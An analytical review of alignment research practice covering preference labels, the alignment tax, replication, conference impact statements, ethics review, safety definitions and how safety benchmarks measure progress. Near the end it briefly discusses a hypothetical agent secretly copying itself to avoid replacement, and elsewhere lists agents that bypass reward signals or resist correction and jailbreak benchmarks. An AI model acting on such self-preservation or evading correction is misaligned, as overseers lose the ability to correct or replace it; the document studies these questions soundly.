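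These results probably overstate the advantage of machine data. The win rates come from a language model, gpt-oss-20b, which may favour some of the same qualities as the model that labelled the training data. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions on each task and agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. But on summarization they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time, so the check offers little reassurance. The team also modelled its machine-made conversations on the structure of the dataset used for the helpfulness test, which may have given them an advantage over human data from elsewhere. On price, however, the comparison favours human data, because it uses a low estimate based on one earlier project.

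Even a perfect comparison of human and machine labels by win rate would show only how useful they are for training. Human labels also add new observations of what people prefer, which machine labels don't. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats machine labels as biased wherever a machine's chance of preferring an answer differs from a human evaluator's. Developers still need some human labels to measure that bias. On this view, cheap machine labels are a reason to spend the budget for human labels more carefully, perhaps on cases where people disagree or a mistake would do serious harm.

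### The alignment tax

Alignment may also make a model less capable. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) defines the alignment tax as the performance a chatbot loses when developers make it behave safely and in line with human values and intentions. The paper measures this loss by raising the strength of an alignment method from 0 to 2 and testing two models before and after.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, at 0 | Llama 3.1 8B, at 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0 | Qwen 2.5 7B, at 2 |
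|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight. That is true of Llama, but Qwen lost nearly 17 points in mathematics. Both models became more truthful, so whether the method made them worse overall depends on how much someone values mathematical accuracy compared with truthfulness. A researcher who calls only the mathematics score "performance" will see a tax, much as researchers in the 2022 study took "improvement" to mean higher accuracy.

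The alignment tax varies with the method and the model. Askell and colleagues reported in 2021 that modest interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* cites more recent findings that untuned models do better on reasoning benchmarks, and that tuning makes a model's confidence a less reliable indicator of whether it is right.

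An average can also hide differences between languages. If safety tuning made a model slightly worse in English and much worse in Swahili, a mostly English test would show only a small loss. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) examines whether the loss is unequal across users of different languages. It compares large models with versions of the same models from which researchers have removed the mechanism for refusing requests.

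Researchers can defend their concern with cost by arguing that a safety method does no good unless developers use it. A company in a competitive market may skip a method that is expensive or weakens its product. Suppose a cheap method prevents half of some harm and nine in ten developers adopt it, while an expensive method prevents 90 per cent of the harm but only one in ten adopt it. If the developers are otherwise alike, the cheap method prevents 45 per cent of the harm overall and the expensive one prevents 9 per cent.

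There is some evidence that simpler alignment methods are used more widely. *Direct Preference Optimization* claims that its simplicity "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to training models on human preferences, and Banerjee and colleagues now describe such methods as a typical part of tuning. This doesn't show that models became safer, because a simple tuning method works equally well for bad aims. *ActiveUltraFeedback* warns that someone could use its method to tune models towards "undesirable preferences" more efficiently.

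The argument also assumes that the cheap method prevents some of the same harms as the expensive one. If it prevents common, minor harms but misses a rare catastrophe, wide adoption won't compensate for that failure, and developers may feel less need for the expensive method. Still, alignment researchers have a better reason to value efficiency than most of the papers in the 2022 study gave. Supervision has to keep pace with the models it covers, so its usefulness depends partly on whether it can scale.

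### Novelty, repair and replication

Most academic fields reward novelty, but Birhane and colleagues (2022) found that machine learning researchers mostly claimed it for a new method or theoretical result. Very few presented their contribution as a known method applied in a new area or as a philosophical argument, and they rarely criticized the datasets, methods or goals of other papers. A researcher who repaired a harmful dataset would have trouble presenting the work as novel, and would still be under pressure to report results on the old version.

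Novelty and criticism overlap more in alignment research. A researcher who finds a new way to make a model misbehave also shows that a safeguard fails. Some of the machine learning papers in the 2022 study also combine the two, including one that presents "the first attack algorithm proposed for this threat model".

But credit for being first gives researchers little reason to do follow-up work. If one team publishes a defence against a known attack, another could test it on newer models and find that it still works. That result would be useful to anyone who relies on the defence, but the second team would have no new attack or defence to report and might reasonably expect reviewers to be unimpressed.

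Navaie argues that independent verification matters more in alignment than elsewhere, because a model that behaves well 99.9 per cent of the time could still fail catastrophically in the rest. In his pilot, none of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the proportion that do is 0 to about 28 per cent, and Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research.

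That conclusion is too strong. He counted only verification cited in the papers themselves, and other teams can rarely replicate a result before its authors publish it. His finding still has some value because authors can arrange an outside audit before publication, but searching later papers that cite these ten would be a better test. Navaie is now extending the study to at least thirty papers with a second coder.

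There is even less evidence on negative results. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI researchers seldom publish them, and suggests this is partly because such papers tend to be rejected and get few citations. It discusses AI in general, so alignment researchers might publish them more or less often. Neither Navaie nor Smart and colleagues counted how many attack and defence papers make only small changes to earlier ones, so their figures can't show whether alignment has too many such papers.

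Some researchers publish work whose main contribution isn't a new method. Banerjee and colleagues compared existing ways of tuning models and reported that mixing human and machine data generally did no better than using one of them alone. They also found that one widely used human dataset gave much worse results than another, even after standard cleaning. The audits of machine judges described earlier are another example. These studies show that researchers criticize and repair existing work, but not how conferences and employers reward this compared with new methods.

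Funders could pay for more replication work. Smart and colleagues mention the £15 million Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute as an example of government funding, but don't say how much of it, if any, goes to replication. Navaie proposes that researchers commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim, and that others earn money and career credit for finding flaws.

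Machine learning also has habits worth inheriting in alignment research. Navaie credits the wider field with shared public tests, reproducibility checklists and a growing expectation that authors release their code and data. However, only one of the ten alignment papers in his pilot met his standard for transparency.

Replication may also become easier. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an AI system called Faraday that reproduced claims from a number of papers. It also failed on several papers whose results its developers trust, so they don't treat its failures as evidence against a paper.

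## Societal need and harm

Replication can show that an alignment method works as its developers claim, but not whom it helps or what harm it might do. A paper can be about harm without discussing any harm that its own contribution could do, so alignment researchers may still need prompting to consider this, even though their field exists largely to prevent harm.

Suppose a team finds a prompt that makes most chatbots explain how to build a weapon, and publishes it so that companies can fix the fault. The paper is about harm, but the team may not discuss the chance that criminals will use the prompt before the companies act. The team may also leave out whose need the paper serves. The companies get a free test of their products, while the public benefits only if the companies fix the fault.

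Of the papers that Birhane and colleagues graded, none of the twelve closest to alignment mentions a harm that its own methods could cause. Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed don't say whose values they mean.

### One alignment paper on the 2022 scales

*Constitutional AI* is a useful example of how the 2022 study's two four-level scales might apply to alignment. In that paper, also from 2022, Anthropic's researchers replaced human labels of harm with about ten written principles. The grades here are only illustrative.

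The team presents its method partly as help for people who will have to supervise more capable AI systems. This fits the third level because it states a need and gives some explanation of how the method serves it. A stricter annotator might object that supervision is a need of the companies that build AI systems, and ask for more about how anyone else benefits.

The grade for harm is harder to decide. The paper is about preventing harmful answers, but the scale covers harm the work itself might do. The team concedes that automation could make decisions less transparent and that its choice of principles was "fairly ad hoc". If this counts only as a mention of harm, the paper belongs at the second level, though an annotator who gives weight to the team's call for wider input could reasonably choose the third.

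Either grade would put *Constitutional AI* above 98 of the hundred papers in the 2022 study. But if annotators gave credit for the topic alone, almost every alignment paper would score well, and the scale would not distinguish between them. The comparison also favours *Constitutional AI* because the hundred papers date from before the main conferences began asking authors about harm.

### The NeurIPS experiment of 2020

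In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a team of ethics experts. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

The average broader impact statement at NeurIPS 2020 was 169 words long. In about 10 per cent of papers, the authors effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical or general work. This happened in a quarter of theory papers, compared with 1 per cent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, in the paper that introduced GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

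Authors therefore wrote far more about consequences than those in the 2022 study had, though not always about harm. Words meaning "positive" appeared in 90 per cent of the statements and words meaning "negative" in 80 per cent. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude proxy, since authors can describe a benefit without calling it positive. The counts do fit what Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos found by reading a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Some authors left out negative impacts, denied that there were any, or mentioned them only briefly.

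The most common themes in that sample were bias (24 per cent), robustness and reliability (21 per cent) and privacy (19 per cent). Only 6 per cent of the statements dealt with effects on labour. Many machine learning researchers already work on robustness, so some authors could write about impact without going far beyond their usual technical concerns.

In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and almost half spent less than one. That is enough time to describe a risk, but not to redesign a project. However, some supporters of the requirement said that thinking about impact was the most valuable part, and 16 per cent of respondents sought outside help.

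Ashurst and colleagues' ten main subject areas don't include alignment. The low opt-out rate in work on social aspects suggests that authors write more when their topic is closely related to harm, and alignment researchers may do the same. But they could still write only about the harm they hope to prevent and omit any they might cause.

### Checklists and a stock sentence

NeurIPS dropped the separate section in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and more flexibility. It introduced a checklist that includes a question about whether the authors discussed any potential negative societal impacts. This discussion now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page, but they could use it for anything, so discussing harm took up space they could have used for experiments.

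The NeurIPS checklist makes it easy for authors to admit that they left something out. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "No" to the question about whether it discusses both positive and negative impacts. It briefly mentions one benefit, that the work could reduce p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a striking result), but no harm. The answer is honest, and it may be hard to think of a harm specific to a method like this. Still, the paper fits the pattern in the 2022 study, where authors who foresaw benefits rarely mentioned harms.

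ICML based its 2023 paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist. For its 2026 conference, ICML requires an impact statement, which doesn't count towards the page limit, but authors may copy a stock version stating that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML intends the stock version for papers whose impacts are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning. ICML expects more from authors who work on sensitive applications. For example, a paper on hiring algorithms should acknowledge the risk of bias.

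The stock sentence means that a researcher who proves a theorem doesn't have to invent a risk, and readers don't have to read a paragraph of padding. However, readers can't tell whether a researcher who uses it considered the risks and found nothing unusual, or never considered them. The sentence also doesn't suit much alignment work. A new tuning method does advance machine learning in a general way, but someone can use it to make a model more harmful as easily as to make it safer. Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment papers use the sentence.

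ICML has some ways to encourage fuller answers. On its 2026 review form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces, it asks reviewers whether authors have addressed the societal impact of their work and advises that authors should be rewarded for being open about possible harm. Reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, which can comment on it but not reject it. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

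### How authors fill in the forms

The best recent evidence about checklists comes from natural language processing. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, one of the field's main conferences. Main-track authors were much more likely to report good practice on reproducibility than on ethics and societal impact. Jinnath and Zhao classify 53 per cent of authors as dismissing the potential risks of their work.

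"Dismissing" may be too strong, because the checklist question is whether the authors discussed risks, not whether any exist. An author who answers "no" may have thought of a risk and left it out. But authors are supposed to explain a "no", and about one in six who gave that answer on risks left the explanation blank. Across the whole checklist, about 45 per cent of the explanations for "no" were blank or no longer than ten words. Length is only a rough guide to quality, since a few words can be enough when a question plainly doesn't apply.

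A "yes" doesn't always mean much either. Some authors supported it by pointing to a limitations section that covers only technical details and never considers anyone outside the research. Authors also have a reason to answer "yes" where they can. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of more than 10,000 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. This may be because careful researchers write better papers and follow more of the recommended practices, but an author who sees the correlation could decide to answer "yes" more often.

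*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) also criticizes NeurIPS, arguing that its long checklist doesn't reach a paper's readers and encourages researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy. On this view, a short separate statement would be better, as long as authors had good examples to follow. The 2020 experiment only partly supports this. Many authors wrote poor statements, but NeurIPS gave them few examples and little guidance.

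### Whether the research changes too

If asking about harm works as intended, some researchers will collect different data, run extra tests or release less. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in papers submitted to ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethical concerns, and 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team found 446 later public versions of these papers and compared them with the originals.

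| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the team could observe | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a new passage on limitations or harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as the data or the tests | 5 | 1% |

Researchers left the procedures and methods in question unchanged in 83 per cent of cases. In the other 17 per cent, they made changes such as removing details that identified people, adding safety tests or restricting access to data.

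These figures don't measure the full effect of ethics review. The sample contains only papers that were not accepted, whose authors no longer had to satisfy the original reviewers. Researchers whose papers were accepted may have changed more, since a conference can make acceptance conditional on changes, as NeurIPS did with several papers in 2021. Nishi and colleagues also can't see projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 17 per cent may have changed their work for unrelated reasons.

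A flag can also be mistaken, in which case leaving the research unchanged is the right response. The team read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different kinds of outcome. In six, the authors were already following the relevant practice. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Without judging which flags were justified, we can't say how many of the 370 unchanged papers should have changed.

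Those histories do suggest that authors respond to incentives, since they often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Three of the 25 researchers the team invited agreed to an interview. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". Another had recruited 5,000 people for a new round of annotation, but still described review as "an editorial process".

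The rules have clearly changed what authors write, but there is much less evidence that they have changed the research. One likely reason is that review comes late. By the time reviewers see a paper on preference tuning, its authors have already decided whose judgements to collect and paid for them. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend an ethics review early in a project. They also want authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that an unresolved concern doesn't disappear after a rejection.

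### The dangers that safety researchers study

Conference rules apply to all machine learning papers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed only safety research, a broader category than alignment. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers. Papers qualified only if their motivation included the need for safe AI, so every paper in the sample is at least loosely about harm. They sorted the papers by the risk each addresses. The risks are listed here from most to least common.

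| Risk | What researchers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Models that fail on mislabelled, unusual or corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | Systems whose inner workings people can't inspect |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements or poor modelling choices |
| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that do damage while learning by trial and error |
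| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data that someone has altered to cause errors |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change over time |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that bypass their reward signal or resist correction |

The most common category is also the closest to ordinary machine learning. Its recurring problems include low classification performance and poor generalization from noisy labels. For these researchers, making a system safer largely means keeping it accurate in difficult conditions. That can prevent harm, for example when a medical scanner produces a blurred image, but a researcher interested only in accuracy could do much the same work.

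The search terms probably explain some of this. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term for models that cope with noisy data. A search for "align" alone would have found fewer papers on such models. Preference tuning falls under "lack of control enforcement", a category in the middle of the list.

The largest group of papers proposes algorithms and tests them. The second largest simulates agents that learn to act safely, and the third presents frameworks for analysis, including benchmarks and ways of verifying a system. About a tenth of the papers offer algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Relatively few papers test robots or other physical systems in the real world.

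Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this emphasis on practical, tested solutions as continuous with traditional safety engineering. A critic could just as well see it as reflecting machine learning's preference for new methods with measurable results. The review can't show which reading is right, because it classifies risks and methods but doesn't record whether authors considered harm their own work might do.

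### Company system cards

Because the review mostly covers peer-reviewed work, it misses much of what AI companies publish, including system cards. A company releases a system card with a model to explain what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks it found. These cards typically discuss both misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, and misalignment, such as a model deceiving a user, and can do so at far greater length than a conference paper.

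System cards don't go through a conference's peer review, and each company is describing a product it wants people to use. They also cover a particular model, whereas an impact statement covers the research in a paper. A card can report that one model refuses most dangerous requests, but the method used to train it may later be applied to many other models, including some whose developers want them to comply. A company's researchers could therefore discuss harm at length in a system card and barely mention it in the paper that introduces the method.

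A count of papers alone would miss this and might make company researchers seem to think less about harm than they do. But including system cards would mix assessments of finished products with assessments of research.

### Whether safety means only catastrophe

A count of papers that discuss harm also depends on which harms are relevant to safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad definition covers work on bias, privacy and economic harm as well as terrorism, war and AI systems that act on their own.

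Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many safety researchers to agree with this definition when they hear it. But in practice, the field often treats safety as a matter of catastrophic risks from future systems, and work on bias or misinformation as marginal. To settle the dispute, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be best, rather than how people use the word, because the boundaries of a field influence what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts take part in political debate.

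They argue that research on the two kinds of harm is continuous. For example, testing a model's behaviour may miss both deception and some kinds of discrimination that depend on how the model reaches its decisions. Research on the model's inner workings could help with both. They also think that judging every effort on its merits would reduce harm more effectively than first sorting harms into central and marginal ones.

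Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also favour a broad view. They worry that a focus on existential risk excludes researchers with other concerns, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures. They want to place AI safety within technological safety, alongside fields such as aviation safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, however, regret that people increasingly see AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because they think this conflicts with their own definition of it. The difference matters for cases such as mass surveillance, where a system may do great harm while working as its designers intended.

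A narrower definition of AI safety has some merit, because a catastrophe might be irreversible and a label that covers every harm could let a funder claim to support safety by paying for work it would have funded anyway. But these are better reasons to prioritize catastrophic risks than to exclude other harms from the definition. Someone can accept that research on bias belongs to AI safety and still think that preventing a pandemic should come first. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh likewise say they don't mean to diminish the importance of existential risk.

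The definition of safety would affect the grades in a study like the one from 2022. A paper on training models to refuse to help with biological weapons might discuss how attackers could get around the training, but not the people paid to read disturbing text or the energy used. By the narrow definition, it would have covered the relevant harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count harm to data workers and environmental damage from training as matters for safety, so by their definition the paper would have left out two harms that the work itself may have caused.

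## How benchmarks and leaderboards define progress in alignment

To tell whether they are reducing a harm, machine learning researchers usually turn to a benchmark. Shared tests such as ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images, gave scattered research groups a common target and became the usual standard for judging a contribution. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, observes that the field judges empirical work mainly by its effect on one score on a well-known test. A reviewer may therefore reject a simple, promising idea because its author couldn't afford large experiments.

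In 2019, Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli argued that benchmarks both measure progress and influence what a field counts as progress. LaCroix, drawing on their work, describes how this influence reinforces itself. Once one kind of model does well on popular tests, researchers have a reason to keep improving that kind, and alternatives get less attention. Early choices can also persist for decades. LaCroix and Luccioni note that ImageNet relies on a word hierarchy from the 1980s, with labels such as "harlot" and "chimneysweep".

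### Safety scores and general ability

A safety benchmark can mislead if its scores rise whenever models become more capable. A company could then train a larger model, report a better safety score and claim progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. In 2024 they measured how closely scores on a range of safety benchmarks followed models' general ability.

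1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve ability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more than another.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that best separates the models. This sum, the first principal component, accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score.
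3. They scored the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the rank correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. This is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. For *n* models without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank in the same order on both scores, except that the second and third swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean identical orders, and −100 per cent would mean opposite ones.

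Ren and colleagues tested two benchmarks of human preference. The capabilities correlation was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, in which a language model marks answers to 80 conversational questions, and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena. For comparison, ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that benchmarks of alignment with human preferences are very similar to ordinary ability benchmarks.

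This comparison makes the two preference benchmarks look more like ability tests than they are. The 67.5 per cent is the average correlation between two individual tests, whereas the other figures compare one test with a summary of twelve. Most tests will correlate better with the summary than with each other, because the summary averages out the quirks of individual tests. If it accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variation, a typical ability test should correlate with it at about 84 per cent, the square root of 0.708. By this rough standard, MT-Bench correlates with ability a little less than a typical ability test does, and Chatbot Arena correlates much less. Both correlations are still high enough for a company to raise either score by making its model more capable.

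Other safety benchmarks gave very different results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages, a task used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
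| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

On the last four benchmarks, more capable models tended to get worse scores, so a company couldn't improve its results just by training a larger model. Scores on about half of all the safety benchmarks closely followed general ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to follow it than tests of how a model tends to behave. A model can recognize flattery and still flatter its users. But they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because they found that intuitive arguments predicted the results poorly.

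What a benchmark measures can depend as much on its scoring formula as on its subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent confident. Researchers often assess this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another is always 95 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is slightly overconfident, but in its simplest form the Brier score is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because being right more often also lowers the score. Among chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a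 measure of calibration error alone.

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with ability across different models can still be useful for studying one model. In the tuning experiment described earlier, one model improved on TruthfulQA while getting much worse at mathematics, so its higher truthfulness score can't have come from a general gain in ability. Researchers can control for ability in this way by testing a fixed model before and after applying a method. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will keep doing it once a benchmark becomes popular. They point out that Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety metric, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison and scores on it had a 76.8 per cent correlation with ability.

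These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024 or earlier and include Llama 2 and Falcon. A benchmark's correlation with capabilities can also change. ANLI, a test built from examples that the best language models of its day got wrong, may once have measured something distinct from general capabilities, but by 2024 its correlation with them was 81.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues therefore want developers to reassess benchmarks regularly as training methods change.

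Ren and colleagues' other proposals also call for better measurement. They ask the creators of safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with general capabilities, and to look for properties that don't improve with general ability. This would help researchers choose problems, because a property that improves with ability will probably get better without their work. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good. Randomly assigned safety scores would also have a correlation close to zero.

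### Likelihood and severity

Safety engineers estimate how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks by that standard, first sorting them by how well researchers already understood the risk.

| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known, with known triggers | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts | 170 |
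| Anticipated, but not yet well understood | An automated search for new jailbreaks | 33 |
| Documented in other research but rarely treated as a safety problem | Performance that drops on unfamiliar data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Groups of agents that start to behave like a herd | 2 |

Of the 210 benchmarks, 81 per cent test only for risks that researchers already know how to trigger. This sounds worse than it is, because the creators of a fixed test have to decide in advance what to look for, and a risk is no longer unforeseen once someone has written a test for it. The finding is a good reason to use other methods alongside benchmarks, such as open-ended attempts to make a model fail. It is fairer to expect creators to say what their benchmark leaves out, and they did so for only 72 of the 210.

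Yu and colleagues also found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes. Like average accuracy, a pass rate gives every case the same weight. If one chatbot insults a user and another explains how to make a nerve agent, each has failed one test. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. The creators of 14 of these justified the levels with support such as earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The others relied on their own judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

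To get closer to real risk, Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, using refusal rates from a safety benchmark and prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four printed results don't follow from the formula. The last column below gives recalculated values.

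| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Requests not refused, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

For the last two categories, Yu and colleagues print the equivalent of about 1,150 and 120. Those results would be correct if the two categories' prevalences were swapped, so someone probably mixed up the rows, but the table doesn't show which version is right. In either version, refusal rates all above 80 per cent correspond to frequencies that differ by a factor of at least 800.

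The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, but people who want a harmful answer may keep rephrasing their question. The formula also leaves out severity, which Yu and colleagues recommend combining with likelihood. Very few people ask for help with a biological weapon, so such requests would have a tiny calibrated frequency, yet one successful answer could matter more than 901 answers to sexual requests.

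### From a model's answers to its use

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model gives harmful answers would leave out much of what happens when people use it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical medical systems built on the same model. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, one system returns the model's first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system is safer, but testing the model alone could not show this because both systems use the same one.

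An audit of 16 benchmarks examined which aspects of use researchers measure. Two trained coders from outside the team scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on whether it assesses each of eight properties in models. The coders agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87.

None of the 16 benchmarks scores whether an answer helps users check it, for example by citing sources or pointing out uncertainty. This matters for alignment because people can't supervise a system well if they can't check its work. A benchmark that scores only correctness doesn't reward developers for making answers easier to check. Of the eleven benchmarks in the main group, only one got even partial credit for assessing whether users can control how a model reaches its answer.

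Four of the benchmarks do assess how a model interacts with people, but each covers something different. CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user, and Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification when it should. τ-bench tests whether a model follows a company's policies while using tools, and Common Ground tests whether it can clear up misunderstandings during joint work. A developer who wanted evidence on all four would have to combine tests that weren't designed to fit together.

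A test built from real conversations can still be unrealistic. The Arena-Hard benchmark uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, but it scored zero on three properties for which Chatbot Arena had received partial credit, including how a model handles unclear requests and conversations of several turns. Much of the interaction between people and chatbots was lost when researchers turned it into a fixed test.

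The audit covers a small set of benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues chose for their influence and relevance, so benchmarks outside it may well score how easy answers are to check. Models may also help users check answers even when benchmarks don't score this. In a separate experiment, the team prompted three recent models to give this kind of help. One model reached the top score, while another didn't improve at all. Developers therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

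A similar gap exists between a model's answers about how it would act and how it acts. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticizes tests that describe a situation and ask a model to choose a response. In one example, the model is a babysitter and can either keep the child safe or expose it to something potentially lethal. Psychologists who use a questionnaire to measure extraversion have to show that people with high scores also behave in a more extraverted way. The paper argues that researchers have not established this kind of construct validity for AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act.

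Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent with a model that could secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. A questionnaire explains the situation in a few sentences and asks the model whether it would copy itself. An agent at a real company would come across the news of its replacement in an email, among lunch plans, office jokes and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out for itself that it could make a copy, and it would have the tools to try. Good answers to the questionnaire are weak evidence about the agent's behaviour, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their case as preliminary and regard the question as open.

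They include MACHIAVELLI among these questionnaires. In Ren and colleagues' study, MACHIAVELLI looked like a good safety benchmark because its scores didn't rise with models' general ability. But a test can measure something other than ability without measuring how an agent would behave.

### Gaming and trust on leaderboards

Competition on a public leaderboard gives companies a reason to make these weaknesses worse. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) cites several ways rankings can go wrong: removing a tiny fraction of votes can change which model comes first, different formulas can produce different orders from the same votes, and people can rig a ranking by voting strategically. It also cites research reporting that companies have disclosed results selectively and had unequal access to leaderboard data.

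A company can raise its published score without cheating on the test by reporting only its best result. Suppose it privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best of the ten will typically score about 15 points above its true level. If the company publishes only that score, its model will appear better than an equally good rival whose developer tested one version and reported the result.

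Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers about how much they rely on leaderboards. Seven said they choose models mainly on recommendations from people they know. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes over rankings based on fixed tests, and seven wanted leaderboards to include the cost of using each model. Researchers in natural language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the best published results, but those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

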